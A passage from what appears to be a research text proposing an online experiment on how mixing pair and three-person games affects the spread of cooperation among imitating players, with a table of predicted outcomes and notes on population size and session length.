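Suppose 300 people play one anonymous game per round, with new partners each time. At δ = 0.5, a program would put 150 people into 50 groups of three and the other 150 into 75 pairs. Everyone would choose before learning the size of their group, so they would have to use the same strategy for pairs and groups of three. Changing partners each round would limit reciprocity between particular people, and playing one game per round would avoid the effect of playing two games at once.

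The experimenters would assign everyone's choice in the first round, so that 10% or 40% of the population cooperated, and then let people choose freely. Confederates who kept cooperating would be unsuitable, because even a few of them can remove the need for a critical mass of cooperators.

The table gives the predictions for large well-mixed populations of imitators, with T = 1.1 and S = −0.1 except in the last row.

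| Games | From 10% cooperators | From 40% cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs only | full defection | full defection |
| δ = 0.2, G = 0.75, W = 0.25 | full defection | full defection |
| δ = 0.5, G = 0.75, W = 0.25 | full defection | 79% cooperators |
| δ = 0.5, G = 0.45, W = 0.55 | full defection | full defection |
| Pairs only, T = 0.62, S = −0.1 | full defection | full cooperation |

The fourth condition keeps the groups but gives defectors a higher payoff than cooperators in all of them. If cooperation still jumped, the cause would be how people respond to others' behaviour rather than G being above W. The last condition is a Stag Hunt with about the same critical mass as the third, 21%. Comparing the two would show whether people switch to cooperation more easily in groups than in pairs.

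The populations must be large enough that chance doesn't hide the effect of the initial share of cooperators. With the model's weak selection and δ = 0.5, about 9% of populations of 300 would reach the cooperative state if they started with 10% cooperators, and about 93% would if they started with 40%. With populations of 30, these percentages would be much closer together. Each condition therefore needs several large populations, and the results should report the final state of each one. Recruiting that many people is feasible online. Papamichalis and colleagues mention online public goods experiments with about 135,000 players.

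The sessions would also have to be long. If everyone considered copying someone once per round, a large population would need about 60 rounds to rise from 40% to 70% cooperators. The naming game lasted about 45 rounds on average, and the Honduran experiment lasted ten. People may respond to payoffs much more strongly than the model's players, which would shorten the sessions and reduce the influence of chance. To test whether people respond to payoffs at all, experimenters could show half of the populations a former partner's choice and earnings, and the other half only the choice.

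Populations that reach the cooperative state could then continue with fewer group games. If δ fell from 0.5 to 0.2, cooperation should collapse, and raising δ back to 0.5 should not restore it.
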